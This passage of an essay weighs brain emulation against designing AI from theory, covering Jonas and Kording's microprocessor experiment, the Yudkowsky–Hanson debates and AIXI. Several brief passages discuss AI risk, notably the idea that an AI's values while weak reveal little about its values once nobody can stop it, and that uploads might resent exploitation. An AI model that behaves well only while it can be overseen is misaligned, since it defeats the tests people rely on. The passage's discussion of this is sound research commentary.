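If Goertzel is right, people on both routes end up understanding intelligence. The designers of an abstract AI understand it before they switch the machine on, while the copiers understand it years or decades later. Abstract AI's only advantage would then be timing. A curious scientist can wait for that understanding, but someone who wants proof that a machine is safe needs it before the machine runs. In the fast-growing economy that Hanson predicted, a great deal could happen in even a few years. Some of the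 copied workers could be neuroscientists, though, and they would shorten the delay if they ran faster than humans.

### Goertzel's own dates

In the talk where he called the emulation route obvious, Goertzel guessed that it would take until about 2040, because nobody understood the higher functions of the brain. By emulation he meant learning how the brain works and reproducing those processes, though not necessarily in detail. He thought computer scientists who took only inspiration from research on the mind could build a powerful general AI sooner, by 2020. He admitted he had chosen that year partly because it "has a nice ring to it". With enough money and luck, he thought his own system, Novamente, might get there in five years.

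Goertzel considered the computer science route riskier than copying the brain but potentially much faster. It was riskier because the brain is a design that already works, and researchers might not be clever enough to design a mind themselves. It could be faster because they wouldn't have to wait for anyone to map the brain. At the time, Novamente was about 40% complete and had three full-time staff. It controlled a figure in a virtual world, where a human teacher was trying to get it to play fetch and to remember that hidden objects still exist.

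Neither Novamente nor any other program was a general AI by 2020. Goertzel was right that computer scientists would get further than brain emulators, but he had expected people to design the architecture of a mind and then teach it like a baby. Computer scientists made their progress mainly by training networks on enormous amounts of data. Goertzel's date for the brain route, 2040, is still in the future and is earlier than Schons's date for a human emulation, although Schons means a more detailed copy.

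### A perfect copy of a chip

Goertzel's reply to McDermott assumes that people who can observe and alter a machine as they like will find out how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this with a machine that engineers already understood, though not in response to Goertzel. Many neuroscientists believed their field mainly lacked data, and Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether its methods would work if data were unlimited.

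They chose the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor used in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari video game console. A group called Visual6502 had already copied it. The group dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and joined 72 images together. They then traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, using software and their own eyes, much as neuroscientists trace a connectome. The photographs missed one layer of the chip, but the group could infer another 1,018 transistors from the circuit's layout because engineers know that certain wires in such a circuit need a component to pull the voltage up. They filled a gap in the scan by knowing how the circuit works, and nobody can yet do the same reliably for the silent synapses in a brain.

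The resulting simulation tracked the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It could start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and draw their screens. The simulator was very slow and had no joystick circuits, so Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. By the roadmap's strict definition this was an emulation, and a far better one than anybody has made of a brain.

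Jonas and Kording had the equivalent of a sensor on every wire, and Kurzweil had imagined something similar. He compared the brain scanners of 2005 to magnetic sensors placed around a computer, which show roughly where and when something happens but not how. With precise sensors on the circuits themselves, he wrote, engineers can follow the signals and describe how the machine works, as they do when they take apart a competitor's product.

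They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder circuit turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in small stores called registers, an arithmetic unit adds them using one-bit adders made of gates such as NAND. The processor then stores the result and fetches the next instruction.

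### What the experiments found

Neuroscientists often destroy or silence part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did this to every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

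The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so none of the 186 is a Donkey Kong transistor, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some are. Suppose Donkey Kong happens to be the only game that, while starting up, adds two numbers with a carry out of the last column. Breaking the transistors that handle this carry would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other games. A fourth game might also need the carry, and then these transistors would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong.

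Next, they counted each change from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's rate of spiking with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists make similar comparisons, called tuning curves, to show, for example, that a cell fires most for lines at a certain angle. A few transistors spiked much more at a certain brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew the circuit, and none of the five transistors they showed was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Those transistors were probably responding to different stages of the game.

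They also averaged the activity in several regions of the chip, as electrodes and brain scanners do with neurons. The regions had rhythms that looked a lot like those of real brains, including a mixture of frequencies that some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain organises itself in a special way. In the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation. As with neurons, most pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, yet large groups were clearly coordinated.

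To find out which regions influence which, they used a method called Granger causality. It compares two ways of predicting the activity y of one region at time t. The first uses only that region's own past, and the second adds the past of another region, x:

y(t) = Σ a(k) y(t−k) + error

y(t) = Σ b(k) y(t−k) + Σ c(k) x(t−k) + error

If the second prediction is clearly better, x "Granger-causes" y. The version they used also accounts for the other regions. It correctly showed that the decoder affects the processor's status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results. But in Donkey Kong it showed a connection between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers. Nobody could have told the right results from the wrong ones without a diagram of the chip.

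In one analysis, Jonas and Kording looked for six patterns of activity that, added in varying amounts, would roughly reproduce the activity of all 3,510 transistors. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns matched the processor's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The matches are real, but they don't show how the chip carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording also needed the list of known signals to label the patterns, and the builders of Blue Brain had no such list for their piece of cortex.

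An algorithm that examined only the wiring did slightly better. In the part of the chip that holds three registers, it separated transistors that store information from those that invert a signal. It also found a group that controls how the registers exchange data with the rest of the processor, but it could not determine what the registers were for.

The chip also weakens Kurzweil's argument from the genome, because people who don't already know how a machine works can fail to understand it even when its description is very short. Each of the chip's 3,510 transistors has three terminals, and two bytes can identify the wire each terminal touches. The wiring therefore fits in about 21,000 bytes, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's lowest figure for the genome.

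### What the chip says about brains

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, presented the experiment as evidence that people are far from duplicating a brain in electronics. That is a misreading, because Jonas and Kording began with a perfect duplicate of the microchip. They wrote that the wiring map had made the whole simulation possible. Their negative result concerns what people can learn from such a copy.

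The magazine also quoted Michael Lewicki, who studies how brains process information. He agreed that deducing what a circuit does by inspecting its parts is very hard, but he thought a few people's failure with a chip was weak evidence about a whole field developing its own tools over decades. He compared the data on brains to early records of the planets' movements, in which Kepler found laws that Newton then explained with gravity. Lewicki expects neuroscience to need theories of that kind as well as data.

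Other neuroscientists disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading", because brains and processors differ in so many ways. Anthony Zador thought Jonas and Kording had said openly what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Jonas and Kording listed many differences, most of which should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. The chip has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it does the same thing every time.

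In one respect, though, the chip is harder to study this way than a brain. The same processor runs Donkey Kong and Pitfall, and the difference between them is in the program on the cartridge, so someone who searches the transistors for it is looking in the wrong place. Much of what an animal has learned is in its brain's connections, which an experimenter can cut. Silencing neurons has taught researchers, including Shiu's team, a good deal about how flies feed, but that team studied a narrow behaviour and knew the circuit's inputs and outputs in advance.

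Jonas and Kording recommended much the same approach. They thought their experiments on single transistors would have worked better if they could have made the processor repeat one operation, such as addition. They also wrote that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. The engineers in Kurzweil's example already know about clocks, registers and adders when they open a competitor's product, and they use their sensors to find out how it combines them.

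The experiment therefore raises a problem for Goertzel's plan but does not refute it. It shows that unlimited access to a copy does not produce understanding if people only run standard analyses on it. Jonas and Kording ran a fixed set of analyses on three games, whereas Goertzel's science of intelligence would have to develop over decades, as researchers formed guesses, tested them on the copy and improved them. His plan needs good guesses about what brains compute, and a scan doesn't supply those, so McDermott's first objection applies after an upload as well as before it.

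### Porcelain and mainframes

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, doubt that reverse engineering is the right way to think about brains. They distinguish two things people have reverse engineered, a substance and a computer. Their example of a substance is Chinese porcelain, which Europeans bought in huge quantities but for centuries could not make. A Saxon alchemist, Johann Böttger, produced true porcelain in 1708. In 1794 the English potter Josiah Spode introduced bone china, a new kind of porcelain containing cattle-bone ash.

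Guest and colleagues describe this as a search. The potter has a set of possible ingredients I, a set of possible methods and a target substance T, and looks for ingredients I′ from I and a method m whose product m(I′) has every relevant property of T. These properties include whiteness and translucency, but the recipe can be different.

Their other example is IBM's System/360 computer, which the Soviet Union and its allies reverse engineered during the Cold War. A copy of a computer succeeds if it computes the same things, even if its parts are quite different. Looking or behaving like the original in other ways is no evidence that it does. Guest and colleagues accuse neuroscientists of saying that the mind is a computer and then studying it as if it were porcelain, for example when they argue that an artificial network works like a brain because activity in the two is correlated.

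They count Jonas and Kording among the researchers who treat the study of the mind as reverse engineering. Yet the chip experiment is good evidence for their own argument. The Atari processor's rhythms and correlations resembled those of a brain, although the two work in completely different ways. A neuroscientist who judged by these similarities would have wrongly concluded that they work alike.

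Guest and colleagues also criticise the beliefs they call makeism. A makeist thinks that people can remake cognition in a computer and that doing so would explain it, or that nobody can explain cognition without remaking it. Porcelain gives some reason to doubt that making something explains it, since Böttger succeeded in making it long before chemists could describe what happens to clay in a kiln. The person who copied the calculator gate by gate is another counterexample. Goertzel is not quite a makeist, because he expected the explanation to come from experiments on the copy.

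Guest and colleagues go further and argue that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of something that nobody engineered. This seems too strong, because Lappalainen's team made sense of part of the fly's visual system, starting from a good guess about what the circuit is for.

### The brain as a model for machines

In 2012, the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, Nature published short essays by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Demis Hassabis, the biologist Dennis Bray and the computer scientist Amnon Shashua on whether machines should imitate the brain. Brooks thought computer science and neuroscience had been copying each other in a circle. Turing based his abstract computer on a person doing sums with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic gates, and neuroscientists have since run models of the brain on computers and called the brain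 a computer. Brooks thought this habit was keeping people from better ideas. On that view, applying neuroscience to a processor would continue the circular copying.

Bray wrote that engineers who want intelligent machines should go on using silicon, but that anyone who wants to reproduce a human brain will need other materials, perhaps something like living cells. He asked how a single line of code could represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of different proteins. Shiu's fly model treats synapses at least that crudely, and most of its predictions were right, but none of them depended on memory, where those proteins are most likely to matter.

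Shashua, who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gave a reason to doubt the last of Goertzel's four steps. Signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a computer, so the brain does many things in parallel and learns from few examples. Computers are fast and have vast memories, and Mobileye's software learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of pictures. He thought that understanding how the brain performs its tasks would help AI enormously, but that the best design for a computer would still differ from the brain's. Many of the principles extracted from a brain might be ways of coping with slow signals.

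Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years earlier, was the most enthusiastic about learning from brains. He wanted AI researchers to study the brain's algorithms, Marr's middle level of explanation, rather than its individual cells. The cells that help animals navigate, for example, might suggest new programs. He also suggested that trying to "distil intelligence into an algorithmic construct" might be the best way to understand mysteries such as consciousness and dreams.

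That would be a strong argument for abstract AI if researchers wrote minds as readable algorithms, since they could understand a mind by reading its algorithm. But DeepMind became famous mostly for trained networks such as AlphaFold, and a biologist does not learn why a protein folds as it does by reading AlphaFold's weights.

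## Yudkowsky's case for understanding first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted researchers to understand intelligence before anyone built it. He thought that people who planned to copy a brain were mostly avoiding the work of finding out what intelligence is. He made this case briefly in a comment under *A Premature Word on AI*, a post he published on 31 May 2008.

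### The conversation with Kurzweil

In the comment, Yudkowsky recalled asking Kurzweil why he kept talking about brain modelling. As he remembered it, Kurzweil said that this way nobody has to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that doing something without understanding it is always the hardest way to do it. Kurzweil then added that people don't believe anyone can understand intelligence, but brain modelling clearly shows them that AI is possible.

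If Yudkowsky remembered the first answer correctly, it conflicts with *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how each brain region works before reproducing it. The second answer fits the book, but Yudkowsky objected that Kurzweil also used brain modelling to reassure people that AIs would be benevolent. The idea of a copied brain is useful for arguing that AI is possible because it assumes very little. An argument that AI will be kind should consider unfavourable cases, and a copy of a human being is one of the most favourable because it starts out with human values.

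"Always the hardest" is too strong. Someone who doesn't know arithmetic might well find it easier to copy a calculator than to discover arithmetic first. Which way is harder depends on how hard it is to gain the understanding, and nobody knew how hard that would be for intelligence.

Yudkowsky also claimed that people who model a system come to understand it abstractly, though they may understand it abstractly without modeling it. For example, engineers building walking robots don't duplicate human nerves, muscles and bones, because by the time they know enough to make any progress, they can build legs differently. If brains are similar, people trying to emulate them will learn so much that they will stop copying and write an AI instead.

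The evidence on this is mixed. Izhikevich studied the standard neuron equations and found ones that take less computation, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Jonas and Kording ran standard analyses on a perfect copy of a processor and couldn't learn how it works. Modellers do learn from their models, though perhaps only about the parts.

### Feathers and beaks

Yudkowsky wrote that many early flying machines had feathers and a beak, and that they didn't fly. Their builders didn't know what holds a bird up, so they couldn't tell which features mattered and copied the ones they could see. He thought exact imitation seemed plausible only to people who found flight so mysterious that they couldn't imagine solving it.

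He developed the point later that year in "Failure by Analogy". An alchemist who puts yellow glaze on lead makes it look more like gold, but it is still lead. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they expected a neural network to think because it was a web of connected units like a brain. He suggested asking inventors to explain their machines to someone who has never seen the thing they are imitating. The Wright brothers could have said that their wings push air downwards and that this holds the aeroplane up, but someone who has bought a supercomputer because it performs as many operations per second as a brain can't give a similar explanation of how it would think.

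The Wrights understood less than this suggests. They calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wings, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected, they built a wind tunnel and measured small model wings until they had better values. Mathematicians were only then working out why wings produce lift. The Wrights also took the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching birds. The Montgolfier brothers knew even less when they launched a hot-air balloon in 1783, since they believed that smoke made it rise. So people have built flying machines with partial theories and even wrong ones, although in each case they had something to test besides a resemblance to birds.

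The comparison with birds is a better argument against some brain-inspired AI than against emulation. In "Failure by Analogy", Yudkowsky allowed that if two processes have nearly identical internal structure, someone may almost be able to prove that they will do the same thing. The Oxford roadmap's definition of emulation requires this kind of match. Yudkowsky warned that a single difference could invalidate the inference, so the disagreement is again about how exact the copy must be.

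A reader of the post pointed out that a sufficiently exact simulation of a bird would fly in simulated air. A simulated brain's answers are as real as the sums from a copied calculator, even though nobody can travel on a simulated bird. Yudkowsky agreed that uploading would eventually succeed if people were willing to run flawed uploads and debug them, which he considered unethical. He said the question was which method would succeed first.

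Hanson replied, under another of the posts, that if aeroplanes had been hard enough to design, people might well have flown first by emulating birds. That seems right. People succeeded by design when two bicycle makers with a wind tunnel could work out the theory, but we can't infer from this how hard the theory of intelligence is.

### What would count as understanding

In *Dreams of AI Design* (26 August 2008), Yudkowsky tried to say what a real explanation of a mental ability looks like. Aristotle thought that the brain cools the blood and that humans, with their large brains, are therefore more contemplative. An engineer who believed this might try to build a contemplative computer by chilling it. But he couldn't use the theory to predict what the computer would do. He would have to imagine being contemplative and see what came to mind. Yudkowsky thought that people who say intelligence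 "emerges" from large numbers of neurons are in the same position, because they still use their own brains to fill in what "intelligence" means.

His examples of success came from probability and game-playing. People can go round in circles saying that evidence is whatever justifies a belief. Bayes's theorem replaces this with a calculation:

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

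P(H|E) is the probability of a hypothesis H once the evidence E is known. Suppose burglars break into a house on one day in 1,000, small earthquakes are equally common and unrelated to burglaries, and the alarm sounds whenever either happens and at no other time. On any day the odds of a burglary are 1 to 999. The alarm is certain to sound if there is a burglary and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sounding otherwise, so hearing it multiplies the odds by 1,000 and makes them about even.

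If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, the chance of a burglary drops back to 1 in 1,000, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. People make this inference without knowing how. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out general rules for it, based on which facts stop being relevant to each other once other facts are known. A programmer can give a machine those rules without mentioning people. Similarly, nobody can program a computer to make "good moves" at chess until they know how to search a tree of possible moves in which each player chooses the move that is worst for the other.

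These explanations meet the standard that Lillicrap and Kording later proposed, since a programmer can use them to program the ability directly. But they cover only fragments of intelligence. Yudkowsky called Bayes's theorem only a first step, because it doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. When a reader asked what he would do with a government crash programme, he said he would rather have $5 million a year for ten researchers and ten students, and perhaps another $5 million a year for outside projects. With luck, he said, they would be ready to start writing code in less than a decade.

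### Failure and dangerous success

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) listed five plans for building AI without understanding it. The plans were to buy a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it, to wait for the internet to become intelligent, to program in an enormous number of common-sense facts, to duplicate a human brain part by part, and to evolve an AI by natural selection. He wrote that the last two would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

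Yudkowsky claimed that people who use an opaque method have no good reason to expect success by any particular date, but he didn't claim that every such method must fail. He compared these people to alchemists, who memorised many things one can do with acid and never suspected that they needed to know about atoms. Once chemists knew about atoms, their work became much easier and they could tell which projects were hopeless.

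He gave no such assurance about the plan to run neural networks on a huge computer, yet it is the closest of the five to how companies built today's most capable systems. The post opens with an acquaintance asking whether he uses neural networks, and he answers "emphatically not". He didn't write there that they couldn't work, but someone who took his advice in 2008 would have pursued something else.

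Yudkowsky makes a separate argument about danger, which the success of opaque methods doesn't weaken. He told the same acquaintance that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good, and that for all they knew it might kill orphans.

This applies less to an emulation than to an evolved or trained AI. Someone who copies a kind person has reason to expect the copy to be kind, even without a theory of how kindness works. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, writing that uploading, unlike building a friendly AI from scratch, had some chance of complete success even without exact mathematics for everything. He still expected trouble, because human minds are somewhat unstable even in ordinary conditions. In the 2008 debate he warned Hanson that uploads who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same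 way, or resent being exploited.

Hanson thought that society could handle minds it didn't understand. Pit bull owners don't know how their dogs' brains work, but the law can require them to be able to pay for any damage. He wanted AI developers to show that they could pay too, perhaps by buying insurance, and he expected insurers to demand tests. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view, an AI's values while it is weak reveal little about its values once it is strong. If so, a developer could run every test an insurer asked for and still not know what the machine would do when nobody could stop it. Insurance also fails if the damage is too great for anyone to pay.

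A reader of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* asked why the same argument didn't also show that nobody should build AI before solving the mystery of consciousness. Yudkowsky replied that this would be a legitimate demand on anyone trying to build an artificial consciousness. He was assuming that builders must understand what they are trying to build, which his opponents denied.

When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reopened the post for discussion, a reader called buybuydandavis objected that machine learning routinely produces programs that work and beat other methods, even though people don't understand them. The reader thought Yudkowsky was entitled to prefer one kind of research but had stated his preference as a certainty.

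Another reader had already told Yudkowsky in 2008 that serious researchers had moved on from vague talk of neural networks to statistical learning. Yudkowsky admired that work and said the researchers could often state, at least abstractly, what kind of regularity in the data an algorithm assumes and exploits. By this standard, a spam filter is acceptable if its programmers know why counting words separates spam from other mail, even if nobody has read its thousands of word weights. Such knowledge may be enough to make learning work, but the programmers can't use it to predict what the finished program will do. It therefore addresses Yudkowsky's doubts about whether the approach would succeed better than his worries about whether the result would be safe.

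### Has anyone copied something important without understanding it?

In his comment, Yudkowsky also asked, as a challenge, whether anyone had ever reverse engineered a system by duplicating its lowest level without understanding how the higher levels worked. If so, were there two cases, and was either at all important?

He had put a narrower version to Hanson on a mailing list in November 2007, asking only about people who had copied biology this way for some useful effect. Cars, he pointed out, don't emulate the biochemistry of horses, and sonar doesn't emulate that of bats. Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, admitted that he knew of no important biological case and that this should give people pause. But none of Yudkowsky's examples involved reproducing complicated computation, and Hanson doubted that anyone had ever wanted to do that with a biological system. He said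 people often copy other kinds of system without fully understanding them, as when they record music, port software, duplicate complicated devices or imitate other organisations' procedures.

Recorded music is a weak example. A gramophone can reproduce a symphony for someone who knows nothing about harmony, but it copies only one performance, not the orchestra's ability to play other music.

Emulated game consoles are a better example. The Nintendo Entertainment System contains a version of the 6502, the processor Jonas and Kording studied. Programmers who wrote emulators for it in the 1990s understood what each processor instruction does, and they learned how the graphics chip behaves partly by testing it. They didn't have to know how any game decides where an enemy moves next, and their emulators ran games they had never seen.

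Hobbyists tried both routes with an extra chip that does calculations in the cartridge for *Super Mario Kart*, a game for Nintendo's next console. Emulator writers first worked out what each of the chip's functions computes and wrote their own versions. Later, others opened chips of this kind, read out the stored program and had emulators run it unchanged. The copy was more faithful because it reproduced even behaviour that nobody had thought to investigate.

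Console emulation therefore meets the challenge as Yudkowsky worded it. IBM also sold System/360 computers that could emulate its older 1401, so that customers could keep their old programs. But in all these cases engineers had designed the lowest level of the emulated machine, so these examples don't answer Lee's objection that nobody designed the brain's.

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber supports Hanson's case less than it seems to. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one apart and measured its pieces, and their version, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947. They didn't need to know why Boeing chose each detail, but Tupolev had been designing bombers since the 1920s, and his staff understood flight, structures and engines very well.

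The Soviet engineers needed that knowledge because they couldn't copy everything. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so they had to choose the nearest suitable thickness for each part and check the effect on strength and weight. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns. Someone who knew only the dimensions of the parts couldn't have decided which changes were safe. This case supports Yudkowsky, and people building a brain emulation would have a similar problem wherever their computer model can't match the tissue exactly.

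Selective breeding is the most important of the candidates, since much of the world's food depends on it. Farmers improved wheat, cattle and dogs for thousands of years before Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866. They knew which traits they wanted and that offspring resemble their parents, but nothing about genes or how an embryo grows. People can clearly produce something valuable and complex without understanding how it works.

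But breeding resembles training a network more than emulating a brain, which puts it closer to Yudkowsky's fifth plan than to his fourth. Breeders don't duplicate the lowest level of anything. The animals do the copying, and the breeder only chooses among the results. Breeding also illustrates his worry about safety. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, though nobody selected for that.

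Biologists have since come nearer to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2007. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterium's entire genome, about a million letters of DNA, from laboratory chemicals. They put it into a cell of a related species, which grew and divided under the synthetic genome's control. For weeks the genome had failed to work because a single letter was missing from an essential gene. The team found the mistake by swapping pieces of the synthetic genome with natural ones, which they could do without knowing what every piece was for. In 2016 the institute made a stripped-down version with 473 genes, and nobody knew what 149 of them did.

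In that case, people copied a living thing at a low level without understanding much of it. Their task was still easier than emulating a brain, because the DNA went into a living cell that could already read it, while the emulators have to supply the equivalent of the cell themselves. The copying also came after decades in which biologists learned how cells use DNA. Together, the cases suggest that people can copy what they don't understand if they have something reliable to run the copy on, whether engineers built it or it already existed in nature.

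### Insights or a mass of details

Hanson replied to *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* on 7 December 2008, the day it appeared. He argued that some systems may be just "a mass of details", and that people can master them only by mastering those details. He said that anyone who relies on great insights should ask how often they come and how many AI needs, and he didn't find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then, as a separate question, whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

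In another post the same day, Hanson supposed that there were twenty deep insights and that each made an AI twice as effective. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, but he thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the rest of the world, as Yudkowsky feared. In Hanson's experience, AI researchers kept rearranging a few ideas about architecture (the overall design of a system) while their systems lacked content (the many particular things a mind knows and can do).

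At a debate in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were still missing, each as big as Pearl's work on causes. He said the guess was hard to quantify, and it rested on his impression from reading about what cognitive scientists did and didn't yet understand. As evidence that architecture matters, he pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans but contribute nothing to science. Hanson compared a mind to New York, whose layout is full of mistakes. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because New York already has millions of residents doing specialised things. He also thought chimpanzees might lag mainly because they can't pass on culture.

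Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly wrong about what came next. In December 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Companies have since made a lot of progress by doing something similar, without starting from the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky wanted. But the data was largely human writing, which fits what Hanson had told Yudkowsky, that an AI would need some way to inherit big chunks of what humans already know.

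They also disagreed about whether people could improve an emulation without understanding it. Hanson expected its owners to make it several orders of magnitude more efficient by trying many shortcuts and checking that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky compared this to emulating a whole bird and then making the emulation a thousand times more efficient without knowing how birds fly. He thought this was a much stronger claim than proposing the emulation alone, and added that anyone who could do it could also make the emulated people smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. The roadmap's estimates partly support him, since coarser models need far less computing. Trial and error might find such shortcuts, but only if the details they remove don't matter.

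### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

By 2025 companies were building powerful AI without the understanding Yudkowsky had asked for, and some people had concluded that there was nothing to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argued against that conclusion in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, they warn that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In the supplement, they write that researchers "grow" modern AIs and concede that earlier attempts to understand intelligence hit dead ends for years.

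The book's warning doesn't depend on whether intelligence can be understood, because an AI that nobody could ever understand might be just as deadly. But the question matters for what Yudkowsky and Soares think should happen after governments stop the race to build such machines. If people can develop a mature science of intelligence, they may eventually be able to build a superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to such a science, but they give four reasons for believing it is possible.

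One argument for Yudkowsky's view is that scientists have often explained things that others declared inexplicable. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle" beyond chemistry and physics, and he was wrong about life. But the example supports Yudkowsky only partly. Biologists did explain life without a vital principle, but much of what they found was a mass of details, including thousands of proteins with their own peculiar jobs.

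Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence has regularities. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas humans designed nuclear reactors with brains that evolved when people were chipping stone axes. If every task needed its own principles, humans would have had to evolve a special brain area for reactors, so they conclude that evolution must have found some general pattern. This is a good argument that something general exists, but the pattern may be in how brains learn, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect, rather than in the finished mind. ChatGPT also handles many kinds of tasks, yet Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there may be no short, complete description of how it works.

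Their third reason is that a level of explanation seems to be missing between neurons and everyday psychology. They compare the explanation they hope for to a mechanic's understanding of a car's gears, which lets the mechanic predict how the wheels turn but not what happens when the teeth wear down. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than any formal model of the brain can, so behaviour must have some structure that people could make explicit. Some patients with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words again and again, which suggests a calculation that small disturbances don't upset.

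The mother is a doubtful example by Yudkowsky's own standard. In *Dreams of AI Design* he said that people who predict a mind by imagining themselves in its place are using one unexplained brain to model another. She shows that prediction doesn't require simulating the child's neurons, but she makes her predictions with billions of neurons of her own. Her success is therefore weak evidence that a mind can be described briefly enough to fit in a textbook.

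Finally, they point to progress that researchers have already made. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superhuman at chess, and its programmers could inspect any piece of its code and say what it was for. Computer scientists have also answered questions that once seemed purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, but a method called minimum message length gives a better test. It scores a hypothesis H by the length of the message needed to state it plus the length needed to state the data D with its help:

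total length = L(H) + L(D given H)

Suppose the data is a string of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1. Someone who says a witch chose the digits has a short hypothesis but must still list all 1,000. Someone who says "alternate, starting with 0" might need 50 binary digits to state the rule and hardly any more for the data. The second message is much shorter overall, so the rule is the better explanation.

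This is real understanding, and researchers reached it without copying a brain or training a network. It belongs to Marr's top level because it specifies what a good reasoner should compute. But it doesn't provide a practical way to find the shortest message, and a reasoner with limited computing power needs one too.

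## AIXI and the mathematical theory of agents: the abstract route in practice

The minimum message length method ranks explanations but doesn't choose actions. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined a similar preference for short descriptions with a rule for choosing actions, and called the result AIXI. It is probably the most complete attempt so far to write down what an intelligent agent does. Hutter used probability theory, decision theory and the theory of computation, but didn't draw on neuroscience.

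### An agent in one formula

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. A chess player might get 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 after every other move. The agent doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every one that a computer program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this rule for choosing the action a in cycle k:

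aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be producing the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The reference machine U is a general-purpose computer that takes the agent's actions and prints the resulting observations o and rewards r. A program is included only if its output matches everything the agent has seen so far, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until cycle m, the end of the agent's life. Each Σ before the brackets sums over the environment's possible responses, and each max assumes that the agent will choose as well as it can in that cycle. The argmax picks the action that begins the best plan.

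Suppose AIXI has two buttons and one press left, and only three programs fit its history (in reality, infinitely many would). A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left button, while a 4-bit program and a 5-bit program each give 1 for the right. The left button scores 2^−3, or 0.125, and the right scores 2^−4 + 2^−5, or about 0.094, so AIXI presses left. If it had more presses and the left button gave no reward, the 3-bit program would no longer fit and AIXI would switch to the right.

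AIXI learns entirely by dropping programs in this way. It experiments only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by experimenting. Hutter left logic out of the formula and expected AIXI to pick it up if logical reasoning increased its reward, though he had not proved that it would. He called AIXI a mathematical solution to the problem of AI, but also "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

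### A score for intelligence

Shane Legg, Hutter's student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with him on a way to compare agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked through psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, this became

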